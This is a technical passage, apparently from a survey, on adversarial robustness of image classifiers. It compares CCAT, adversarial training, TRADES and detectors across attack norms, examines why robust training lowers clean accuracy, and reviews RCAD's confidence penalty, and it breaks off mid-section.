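Stutz and colleagues chose the confidence threshold τ using 1,000 held-out test images. They set it so that the model would accept at least 99% of the images it classified correctly. This method uses no attacked images, so a developer can set τ without knowing what attacks to expect. On SVHN, τ was about 0.6 for CCAT and 0.56 for adversarial training.

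Researchers often rate detectors by averaging over all possible thresholds. Stutz and colleagues did not, because they considered a classifier that rejects many good images unacceptable, however many attacks it catches. Requiring the classifier to keep just 98% or 95% of correctly classified images improved the results only slightly.

They then extended robust error, the complement of robust accuracy, to models that can decline to answer. The thresholded robust error is

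(number of test images for which some allowed version passes the threshold and gets a wrong label) / (number of test images for which some allowed version passes the threshold)

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 images. It rejects every allowed version of 15 of them, and for 394 others the attacker finds a version that the model gets wrong with confidence above the threshold. The error is 394/985, or 40%. The unmodified image counts as an allowed version, so an ordinary mistake that passes the threshold is also an error. With τ = 0, the formula gives the usual robust error. A rejection never counts as an error, even if a person could still read the image.

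An alternative is to count only the correctly classified images that an attacker can turn into accepted mistakes. For half-clean adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this share is 47.6%, compared with a thresholded robust error of 62.7%. Stutz and colleagues preferred the robust error because it also includes mistakes on clean images. This favours CCAT, since adversarial training makes more of those mistakes.

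### The attacks

Stutz and colleagues trained every defence of their own on L∞ attacks only, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They then tested six kinds of change:

- L∞ changes within the training budget, which the models had seen;
- L∞ changes with a larger budget, which is 0.06 on SVHN and CIFAR-10;
- L2 changes of length 3 on MNIST and 2 on the other datasets;
- L1 changes, where the absolute changes add up to at most 18 or 24;
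- L0 changes, where the attacker may alter 15 or 10 pixels as much as they like;
- adversarial frames, where the attacker repaints a border two or three pixels wide.

The frame covers about a third of a 32 × 32 picture. The L0 attack can change a colour value more than 30 times as much as any attack used in training. The tests also included corrupted photos and attacks that start from random noise.

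For each norm, the evaluation combined up to seven attacks, and an image counted as an error if any run found a confident mistake on it. Two of the attacks use the network's gradients: PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 50 runs of 200 steps, and PGD on wrong-class confidence, with 11 runs of 1,000 steps. The others, which only query the network, include a PGD variant that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, Square Attack with 5,000 steps, and 5,000 random changes.

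Pooling attack runs raises the measured error much more for CCAT than for half-clean adversarial training. Under the seen attack on SVHN, the best single run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6% and the next best 13.7%, but all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For half-clean adversarial training, the best run alone produced 52.1% and all runs together 56.0%.

Stutz and colleagues take the gap as a sign that CCAT is harder to attack. The gap also suggests that the search was incomplete, because if different runs succeed on different images, more runs would probably succeed on more of them. Stutz and colleagues released their training and attack code, so others can continue the search. In his later dissertation, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2022), Stutz acknowledges that even robust models are not guaranteed to be safe to deploy.

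### Results with the same network

The models in the next table are all ResNet-20s, so they differ mainly in training method. All figures are errors in percent. In every column except "Clean, no rejection", each model can reject images below its own 99% threshold.

| Dataset | Training | Clean, no rejection | Clean | L∞, seen | L∞, larger | L0 | L1 | L2 | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
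| MNIST | Standard | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.7 |
| MNIST | Adversarial, half clean | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 100.0 | 23.9 | 24.6 | 81.5 | 73.7 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 100.0 | 13.9 | 21.3 | 84.8 | 62.3 |
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 14.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| SVHN | Standard | 3.6 | 2.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| SVHN | Adversarial, half clean | 3.4 | 2.5 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 73.6 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 33.6 |
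| SVHN | Adversarial | 5.9 | 4.6 | 48.3 | 87.1 | 89.4 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 26.0 |
| SVHN | CCAT | 2.9 | 2.1 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 3.5 | 31.7 | 29.0 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 8.3 | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, half clean | 16.6 | 15.5 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 74.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 19.4 | 18.3 | 59.9 | 90.3 | 72.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 79.6 |
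| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 10.1 | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 23.0 | 58.8 | 52.2 | 66.1 |

The case for CCAT is strongest on SVHN, where it has the lowest error in every column. At twice the training budget, its error is 53.1%, compared with 88.4% for half-clean adversarial training. Under L0 attacks, CCAT's error is 3.5%, compared with 73.6%. On MNIST, CCAT does slightly worse under the seen attack, but its error is only 11.9% under the larger L∞ budget, where both adversarially trained models fail on every image.

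On CIFAR-10, CCAT shows almost none of its claimed generalisation to larger L∞ attacks. Its error at 0.06 is 92.4%, compared with 93.7% for half-clean adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues computed robust errors on 1,000 images, so the difference is about 13 images and could easily be chance. Adversarial training without clean photos does slightly better than either, at 90.3%. CCAT also does worst of the three under the attack they were all trained on.

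CCAT also keeps a large lead on CIFAR-10 against attacks in other norms. Its error under L2 attacks is 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for half-clean adversarial training. Somewhat oddly, the L2 attack does far more damage to adversarial training than the L∞ attack seen in training, but does less damage to CCAT. CCAT's low confidence may extend further in the L2 attack's directions, or the L2 search may work less well against a model with such flat predictions. Only stronger attacks could show which explanation is right.

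### Results with other networks

Stutz and colleagues also tested other groups' published models. These differ from CCAT in architecture and often in size, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the network.

| Dataset | Method | Network | Clean, no rejection | Clean | L∞, seen | L∞, larger | L0 | L1 | L2 | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MSD | LeNet | 1.8 | 0.9 | 34.3 | 98.9 | 66.4 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 8.8 |
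| MNIST | TRADES | Convolutional | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 99.9 | 35.5 | 9.0 | 44.3 | 0.2 |
| SVHN | LID | ResNet-34 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 91.0 | 93.1 | 41.6 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | ResNet-34 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 41.5 | 67.5 | 78.1 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | ResNet-18 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 53.2 | 89.4 | 39.2 | 68.6 | 88.5 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | WideResNet-28-10 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 36.9 | 96.9 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
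| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (Mądry) | ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 45.1 | 84.5 | 42.3 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | ResNet-34 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 47.0 | 89.4 | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | ResNet-34 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 49.8 | 97.6 | 90.6 | 70.0 |

MSD (multi-steepest descent) is adversarial training on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together. LID and Mahalanobis are detectors that flag suspicious inputs to a normally trained network.

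Under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, TRADES has an error of 43.5% against CCAT's 68.4% at the training budget, and 81.0% against 92.4% at twice that budget. The TRADES network has about 46.1 million weights, nearly eleven times as many as CCAT's 4.3 million. Stutz and colleagues suggest that TRADES may do better because its network is larger and its training batches contain no clean images. The table doesn't include a large CCAT network, so it can't be used to check this explanation.

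Network size can't explain CCAT's results under the other norms, where CCAT does better despite being the smaller model. Its error under L1 attacks is 58.8%, compared with 96.9% for TRADES. CCAT also beats MSD under both L2 and L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, although MSD was trained on smaller attacks of both kinds and CCAT was trained on neither kind.

The detectors do badly under L∞ attacks, even though Stutz and colleagues attacked them only with the two versions of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the better of the two detectors has an error of 94.1% at the training budget. Stutz and colleagues take this as a reason to train a rejecting model against an attack that accounts for the rejection. Under frame attacks, CCAT and LID tie on CIFAR-10 at 66.1%, so the paper's claim that CCAT beats every other method there is slightly too strong.

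### Clean errors

CCAT's most consistent advantage over adversarial training is its accuracy on clean images. Without rejection, it misclassifies 10.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images, and 19.4% for adversarial training on attacked images alone. Standard training misclassifies 8.3%. On MNIST and SVHN, CCAT's clean error is slightly lower than standard training's. This fits the two-point example, in which a uniform target removes the conflict between neighbouring labels.

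When every model can reject inputs, CCAT's clean error is no higher than standard training's on any of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, rejection lowers CCAT's error from 10.1% to 6.7%, but standard training's only from 8.3% to 7.4%. The threshold rejects few correctly classified images, so CCAT must assign low confidence to a larger share of its clean errors than standard training does.

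## What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

In the CCAT experiments, adversarial training roughly doubled the CIFAR-10 network's error on clean images. Papers on robustness rarely report this increase, because they compare each new model with earlier robust models and not with the standard version of the same network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes the comparison with the standard version for all 186 adversarially trained models that the RobustBench leaderboard lists for its four tests.

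### The gap in published models

For each robust model, Bunzel looked up the published accuracy of the same architecture after standard training, in public model collections or in the paper that introduced the architecture. Bunzel found an exact match for 90 models, used a related network for another 94, and found no match for two. The table gives the difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for the exact matches. Its last column compares every robust model with the best standard model of any architecture.

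| Dataset and budget | Exact matches | Mean gap, same architecture | Range | Mean gap, best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 41 of 98 | −7.92 | −15.76 to −2.18 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 9 of 20 | −4.04 | −6.95 to −0.84 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 10 of 38 | −13.96 | −21.52 to −6.90 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 of 30 | −8.52 | −20.51 to +0.39 | −17.88 |

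The stand-ins look unreliable on CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies the stand-in's accuracy is 95.34%, but this is its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task with a tenth as many classes.

The exact matches aren't controlled experiments either. About a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 used extra training data, and the ImageNet references come from an older training recipe. Both differences make the drop in clean accuracy look smaller than it is. In Hou and Liu's grid, which compares standard and adversarial training of the same network, clean accuracy at 8/255 fell by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 20 on CIFAR-100.

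The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there at 8/255 scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, far above Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network on both measures. Better training has therefore reduced the loss of clean accuracy, whatever its cause.

### A conflict built into the data

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Like the toy problem of Addepalli and colleagues, it has one strong feature and many weak ones. The label is +1 or −1. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the weak features, say 10,000, is normally distributed with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

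The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by twice its mean, which reduces the average's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

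No cleverer rule can combine the two. Among 10,000 clean examples, the strong feature is wrong in about 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must get at least 400 of those 500 right by trusting the weak features over the strong one. The attacker can make the other 9,500 examples look just like those 500, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak features the other. The classifier will again trust the weak features at least four times out of five, which is now a mistake. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ,

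robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

Photographs seem to contain weak features. In their relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues found that small perturbations carry information a network can use on new images. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST with different sets of features and found that adding features less strongly correlated with the label raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

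However, the proof requires a perturbation budget at least as large as the distance between the two class means of each weak feature. At the attacked point, the weak features look exactly as they would in the other class, so the other label is much more likely based on the data alone. The original label is right only if we assume that the strong feature is the one people care about. The task is therefore similar to the two-point example from the CCAT paper, where adversarial training requires different labels at the same point.

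### Correct labels, too few examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that this explains the loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers. If people don't notice the changes to a picture, they classify both versions correctly, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Large networks can fit even random labels, so they should be able to represent such a classifier too. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss to limited training data and show that adding correctly labelled points can make a model worse.

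Their example is a regression problem with three input values. The true answer is a weighted sum with weights (1, 0.1, 1), and the training set contains only the input (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. Many weight vectors fit this point, and the learner picks the shortest, (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1.1, changes the shortest vector that fits the data to (0.55, 0.55, 1).

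The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to 0.45, but the error in the second has risen from 0.1 to 0.45. If the second input value has ten times the variance of the first in the test data, the mean squared error rises from 1.10 to 2.23. With equal variances, it falls from 1.01 to 0.41. A third point, such as (1, −1, 0), would determine all three weights and bring the error to zero. The harm comes from having too few points and a rule for choosing among the weights that fit them that doesn't suit the test data.

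An earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), makes the argument with curves. In its example, the true function is a staircase, and standard training on a few points gives a straight line that stays close to every step. Robust training has to reproduce the flat part of the step around each training point. A smooth curve through those flat pieces can swing far from the staircase where there are no training points.

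On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few training images, mainly on MNIST, and hurt it when there were many. Both findings can be true at different sample sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which the gap first grows with sample size and then shrinks to zero if attacks are weak, but never disappears if they are strong enough to change the true answer.

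### Adding unlabelled images

If too little data causes the drop in clean accuracy, more data should reduce it. One way to test this is robust self-training, which has two steps. The developer first trains a standard model on the labelled photos and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled ones. The developer then trains a second model on all the photos, with both a clean and an adversarial loss.

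Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise in the answers, and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting model is at least as accurate on clean inputs as the standard one. Its robust error is also no higher than its clean error. They then tried the method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 500,000 extra images:

| Training | Extra images | Clean | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
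| Standard | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD training | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |
| Robust consistency training | Yes | 83.2 | 56.5 |

Robust self-training is 4.5 points more accurate than PGD training on clean images and 12.7 points more accurate under attack. Compared fairly, with a standard model trained on the same extra images, it loses 4.6 points of clean accuracy, down from 7.9 with PGD training.

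In the last row, robust consistency training used the images only to keep predictions stable under attack, without training on labels for them, and its clean accuracy was lower than that of plain PGD training. So the improvement depends on the standard model's labels, from which the robust model learns what to predict between the original training photos.

The effect on clean accuracy also depends on which changes the attacker can make. When the allowed changes were rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, training on the worst of ten randomly chosen changes raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Requiring the same label for all allowed changes helps here, probably because new photos of the same objects differ in these ways.

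### How far apart the classes lie

A classifier can be both accurate and robust only if the classes don't come too close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart in L∞, or about 54 brightness levels. An attacker with a budget of eight levels could turn both into the same image, so that no classifier could label both correctly, only if they were within 16 levels of each other. The smallest distance is 0.737 on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, and 0.094 on SVHN, with a budget of 0.031, once three duplicate or very noisy SVHN examples are left out.

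They then proved that a suitable classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier measures the distance from a picture to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. A picture that an attacker has moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. They conclude from this that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

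The measurement doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The L∞ distance between two photos is the largest difference in any of their 3,072 colour values, and unrelated photos nearly always differ a lot in at least one. Apart from near-duplicates, the classes would therefore probably look well separated even with randomly shuffled labels. The classifier in the proof also requires knowing every possible member of each class, which would already solve the classification problem.

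The distance between images in a dataset is also only an upper limit on the distance between the classes. The nearest real photo of a dog may be 54 levels from a photo of a horse, but in some of the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues checked, a change of eight levels was enough to turn one into the other, so the classes are not separated for those images.

A robust classifier can be hard to learn even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers well-separated classes that a robust linear classifier can tell apart perfectly. The number of training examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the number of values in each input, while the number needed for clean accuracy doesn't. This fits Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation that such a classifier exists but the training set is too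 small for training to find it.

Yang and colleagues' own training runs support the same conclusion. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network therefore had enough capacity to fit both clean and attacked training images, and the optimiser found weights that did so, but this accuracy didn't fully carry over to new images.

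Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, closed some of the gap. On SVHN, it raised the accuracy of one version of TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% on clean images and from 54.37% to 62.41% under a ten-step attack. Standard training gained only 0.8 points of clean accuracy from dropout. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped less. It added 1.7 points of clean accuracy to PGD training but slightly lowered its robustness.

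On MNIST, adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. A small network lost 1.7 points with the strictest version of TRADES, but a larger one scored 99.59%, compared with 99.51% after standard training. The larger network still scored 98.73% under a ten-step attack at 0.1.

### Separate statistics for attacked images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* that adversarial examples can also raise clean accuracy on ImageNet. Their method, AdvProp, trains on clean and attacked photos together, with the original label for both. It changes batch normalisation, which normally subtracts the batch's mean from each feature and divides by the batch's standard deviation. At test time, batch normalisation uses averages of these statistics from training. If clean and attacked photos produce different feature values, shared averages fit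 neither kind well.

AdvProp therefore keeps one set of statistics for clean photos and another for attacked ones, while the two share nearly all other weights. At test time, the network uses only the clean set. These are the ImageNet accuracies on clean images, with training attacks of up to 4/255:

| Network | Standard | Mixed training, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
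| ResNet-101 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

For the ResNets, separating the statistics turns a loss of 1.4 to 3.2 points into a gain of 0.4 to 0.8. Training on attacked images with their original labels evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy on clean ones. EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, gained from mixed training even with shared statistics. Xie and colleagues think a strong enough network can learn to handle both kinds of image without separate statistics.

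But AdvProp doesn't show that a single model can be both accurate and robust, because Xie and colleagues didn't test their networks under attack. They did measure accuracy on clean images when the network uses the normalization statistics for attacked images. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest in the family, scores 73.7%, 3.6 points below standard training, while the larger B7 scores 83.3%, 1.2 points below. The loss of clean accuracy seems to remain in the part of the model that learned from attacks, and it shrinks as the network grows.

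Earlier the same year, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) used separate statistics for the opposite purpose, to keep clean photos in the training set without losing robustness. It also concluded that even very deep networks are too shallow for adversarial training.

Hou and Liu's network, which takes the threat level as an input, works on a similar principle. A large version scored 94.19% on clean images and 48.27% under attack at 8/255, but the threat level was set differently for each test. Doubling the weight of clean images in training raised clean accuracy to 94.56% and lowered accuracy under attack to 46.63%. Methods like these avoid much of the loss in clean accuracy by letting the network process clean and attacked images differently, which works only if someone can specify which kind it is receiving.

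### Attempts in 2026 to raise both scores

Some newer methods reportedly improve both clean accuracy and robustness with a single model. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at photos that a model labels correctly but would mislabel after a change of less than 0.8/255. Weakening the training attack on these photos left robustness almost unchanged and could raise clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other photos made the model much less robust.

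Their method, RAAT, uses the weaker attack on the boundary photos and adds a consistency term. For each photo, it makes two ordinary variations, such as different crops, then attacks both and blends the results. The consistency term encourages the prediction for this blend to match the same blend of the predictions for the two unattacked variations.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT raised PGD training's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. An older consistency method had already reached 83.42% and 47.72%, and the remaining differences are about as large as the spread between runs. With a WideResNet-28-10, the gain in clean accuracy was 0.05 points. A ResNet-18 reaches 93% to 95% with standard training, so RAAT recovers less than a tenth of the clean accuracy lost to PGD training.

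In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) applied adversarial training to networks pretrained on ImageNet. They found that 5% of the weights received about two thirds of the total gradient. Their method, SAFT, updates only those weights and freezes the rest, which should preserve more of what the network learned in pretraining.

SAFT did not prevent the loss of clean accuracy. A vision transformer scored 96.26% on clean CIFAR-10 images before adversarial training, 85.04% after full adversarial training and 82.55% after SAFT, with similar robustness for the last two. Updating just 1% of the weights gave 81.51%. Freezing more of the network lowered clean accuracy further, so unnecessary changes to the weights can't be the main cause of the loss. With the TRADES loss, SAFT did slightly better than full training, at 87.00% against 86.24%,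 but that is still nine points below the starting model. SAFT's inventors acknowledge that the trade-off remains.

### Watching the cost build up

Final scores don't show how the loss of clean accuracy develops during training. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) measured clean and robust performance every three epochs of 200 training batches each. A place-recognition model finds where a photo was taken by searching a database for the most similar picture, and its score is the share of photos for which the top result shows the right place. Attacks of 1/255 reduced the scores of two leading models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, to 0.2% or less.

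Kira and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with a method called ARAFT. Both methods train on clean and attacked photos, and both teach the model to rank the right place above the wrong ones when the photo is attacked. ARAFT adds an anchor term that keeps the model's internal representation of the attacked photo close to the original model's representation of the clean one.

After only three epochs, plain adversarial training had lowered SuperVLAD's clean performance on the validation photos by 9.5 points, and ARAFT had lowered it by 2.2. ARAFT later reached an average of 47.3% under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255, with clean performance down 4.6 points. Plain training didn't exceed that average until its clean performance had fallen by 14.3 points, and its average peaked at 56.1%. The pattern was the same for BoQ.

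On four test sets, the averages for SuperVLAD were:

| Fine-tuning | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |

Against the smaller attack, ARAFT and plain training are equally robust, but ARAFT keeps ten more points of clean performance. So nearly half of plain training's drop in clean performance brought no extra robustness at 2/255. At 4/255, the drop did bring extra robustness, and plain training is nine points ahead. When Kira and colleagues removed the anchor from an earlier version of ARAFT, no checkpoint stayed within five points of the original model on clean photos. They suggest that a ranking loss alone lets training rearrange the model's descriptions in ways that damage what it learned before.

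They also fine-tuned a copy of SuperVLAD on the same data without any attacks. It lost 2.8 points on one test set and 6.5 on another, about a third of ARAFT's loss on each. Comparisons between a pretrained model and its robust version usually include this loss in the accuracy lost to robustness, although it comes from the extra training. The study covers retrieval, not classification, so the exact proportions may differ for networks like those in VanillaBench.

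### Where the cost comes from

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. In the self-training experiment, training both the standard and the robust model with extra images reduced that gap to 4.6 points, even though the robust model also became much more robust. Roughly, then, at least 3.3 points of the loss were due to limited data and how training used it, and at most 4.6 to the objective itself, since a larger network or still more data might reduce the gap further.

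Capacity affects how much of the drop in clean accuracy better training can remove. It determined whether there was any drop on MNIST, and whether the drop was large or small in the EfficientNets. Poor optimisation, in the sense of failing to fit the training set, explains little of the drop on CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues' network fitted both clean and attacked training images. The choice of loss function matters more, as the anchor in ARAFT shows.

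Some of the loss in clean accuracy probably comes from the training objective itself. At 8/255, a few per cent of images can be changed to look like another class, and the original label is then wrong no matter how much data the network is trained on. Adversarial training also removes features that are useful on clean images but that an attacker can reverse. A network with enough data and capacity may be able to replace these with features that people use, which would explain why the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed as robust models have improved. The gap would close completely only if the more robust features carried all the same information about the label, and none of these experiments has shown that for natural images at 8/255.

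## What confidence penalties do to clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, while RCAD usually raises it a little. Setlur and colleagues found that RCAD's average accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher than that of standard training on all six image datasets they compared.

### The benchmark results

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and two random subsets of CIFAR-100 with 2,000 and 10,000 training images. Each run trained a ResNet-18 for 200 passes through the training data and kept the weights from the pass that scored best on held-out validation images. Each figure is the average test accuracy over ten runs, in percent, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.12 or less.

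| Dataset | Standard | One-step adversarial training | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 28.5 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | 60.4 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| SVHN | 97.5 | 95.4 | 97.4 | 97.6 |

*Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced ME-ADA, which limits its search by penalising large changes to an image's internal features. It uses entropy only to choose its training images, which keep their original labels, whereas RCAD adjusts the network's weights to raise entropy.

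ME-ADA gets most of RCAD's improvement on CIFAR-10 and full CIFAR-100, about half on Tiny ImageNet and the 2,000-image subset, and none on the other two datasets. ADA, which uses the same search without the entropy term, stays within 0.4 points of standard training on every dataset. Choosing images on which the model is unsure therefore seems to help, even when the model is then trained to predict the original label.

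The comparison favours RCAD in two ways. Setlur and colleagues chose RCAD's settings to work well on these benchmarks, with separate values for the 2,000-image subset, but took the settings for ADA, ME-ADA and adversarial training from the papers that introduced those methods. Zhao and colleagues designed ME-ADA for corrupted and shifted test data, so its published settings may not be the best for ordinary test images.

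The adversarial baseline also takes only one FGSM step, of about 0.05, and loses 2.1 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Multi-step PGD training, which is more usual, lost 7.9 points in the self-training experiment. The table therefore understates how much clean accuracy a developer would usually lose with adversarial training.

The smallest differences need caution. RCAD's lead over ME-ADA on CIFAR-10 is 0.1 points, or about ten test images. Setlur and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.009 for it, but their test accounts only for variation between training runs, not for the choice of test images. They also give RCAD's accuracy on full CIFAR-100 as 77.3% in one table and 77.7% in another, a difference twice as large as RCAD's lead over ME-ADA on that dataset.

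### How much the gain is worth

RCAD adds the most percentage points when labelled images are scarce. Setlur and colleagues trained on six different numbers of CIFAR-100 images and always used the same test set:

| Training images | Standard | Label smoothing | One-step adversarial training | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 21.3 |
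| 2,000 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 |
| 10,000 | 60.4 | 61.5 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| 50,000 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 77.1 | 77.7 |

RCAD's accuracy gain over standard training falls from 2.9 points with 500 training images to 1.3 with 50,000, or to 0.9 using the lower of the two figures for full CIFAR-100. With 500 images, RCAD classifies about a quarter more test images correctly than standard training does. However, the share of errors it removes doesn't grow as the training set shrinks. It removes 3.3% of errors with 500 images, 2.7% with 2,000 and between 3.8% and 5.5% with 50,000.

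This weakens the argument that RCAD works by removing noise features, since RCAD should then help most when there are few training images. Its gain in percentage points is largest with few images, but a model with a high error rate also has more room to improve.

Adding labelled data improves accuracy much more than RCAD does. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 images raises standard training's accuracy by 9.6 points, four times RCAD's gain at 1,000. One-step adversarial training also raises accuracy by 1.3 points with 500 images, but lowers it at every larger size. Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when data is scarce.

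On the larger training sets, RCAD adds less accuracy when the network is wider. With a WideResNet-28-10, it raises accuracy from 81.2% to 81.4% on full CIFAR-100 and from 62.5% to 62.9% on the 10,000-image subset. On the 2,000-image subset, it still adds 2.1 points, from 30.2% to 32.3%. Switching to the wider network raises standard training's accuracy on full CIFAR-100 by 4.8 points, far more than RCAD does with either network. With 2,000 images, RCAD on the smaller network slightly outperforms standard training on the wider one.

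When Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, clean accuracy averaged over seven runs was 77.45% with standard fine-tuning and 77.76% with RCAD. They call the result preliminary, partly because they reused the settings from Tiny ImageNet. The gain of 0.3 points is similar to that of AdvProp, which keeps the original label on attacked images and added 0.4 points to a ResNet-50.

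RCAD lengthens training by up to 30%, compared with 160% for ADA and 185% for ME-ADA. Its entropy term needs a second forward and backward pass, which should roughly double the computation. The measured 30% therefore probably depends on how much time the original setup spent on other work, such as loading images, and the increase could be larger in other setups.

### The long step and the uncertain target

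Setlur and colleagues varied RCAD's step size and its target separately.

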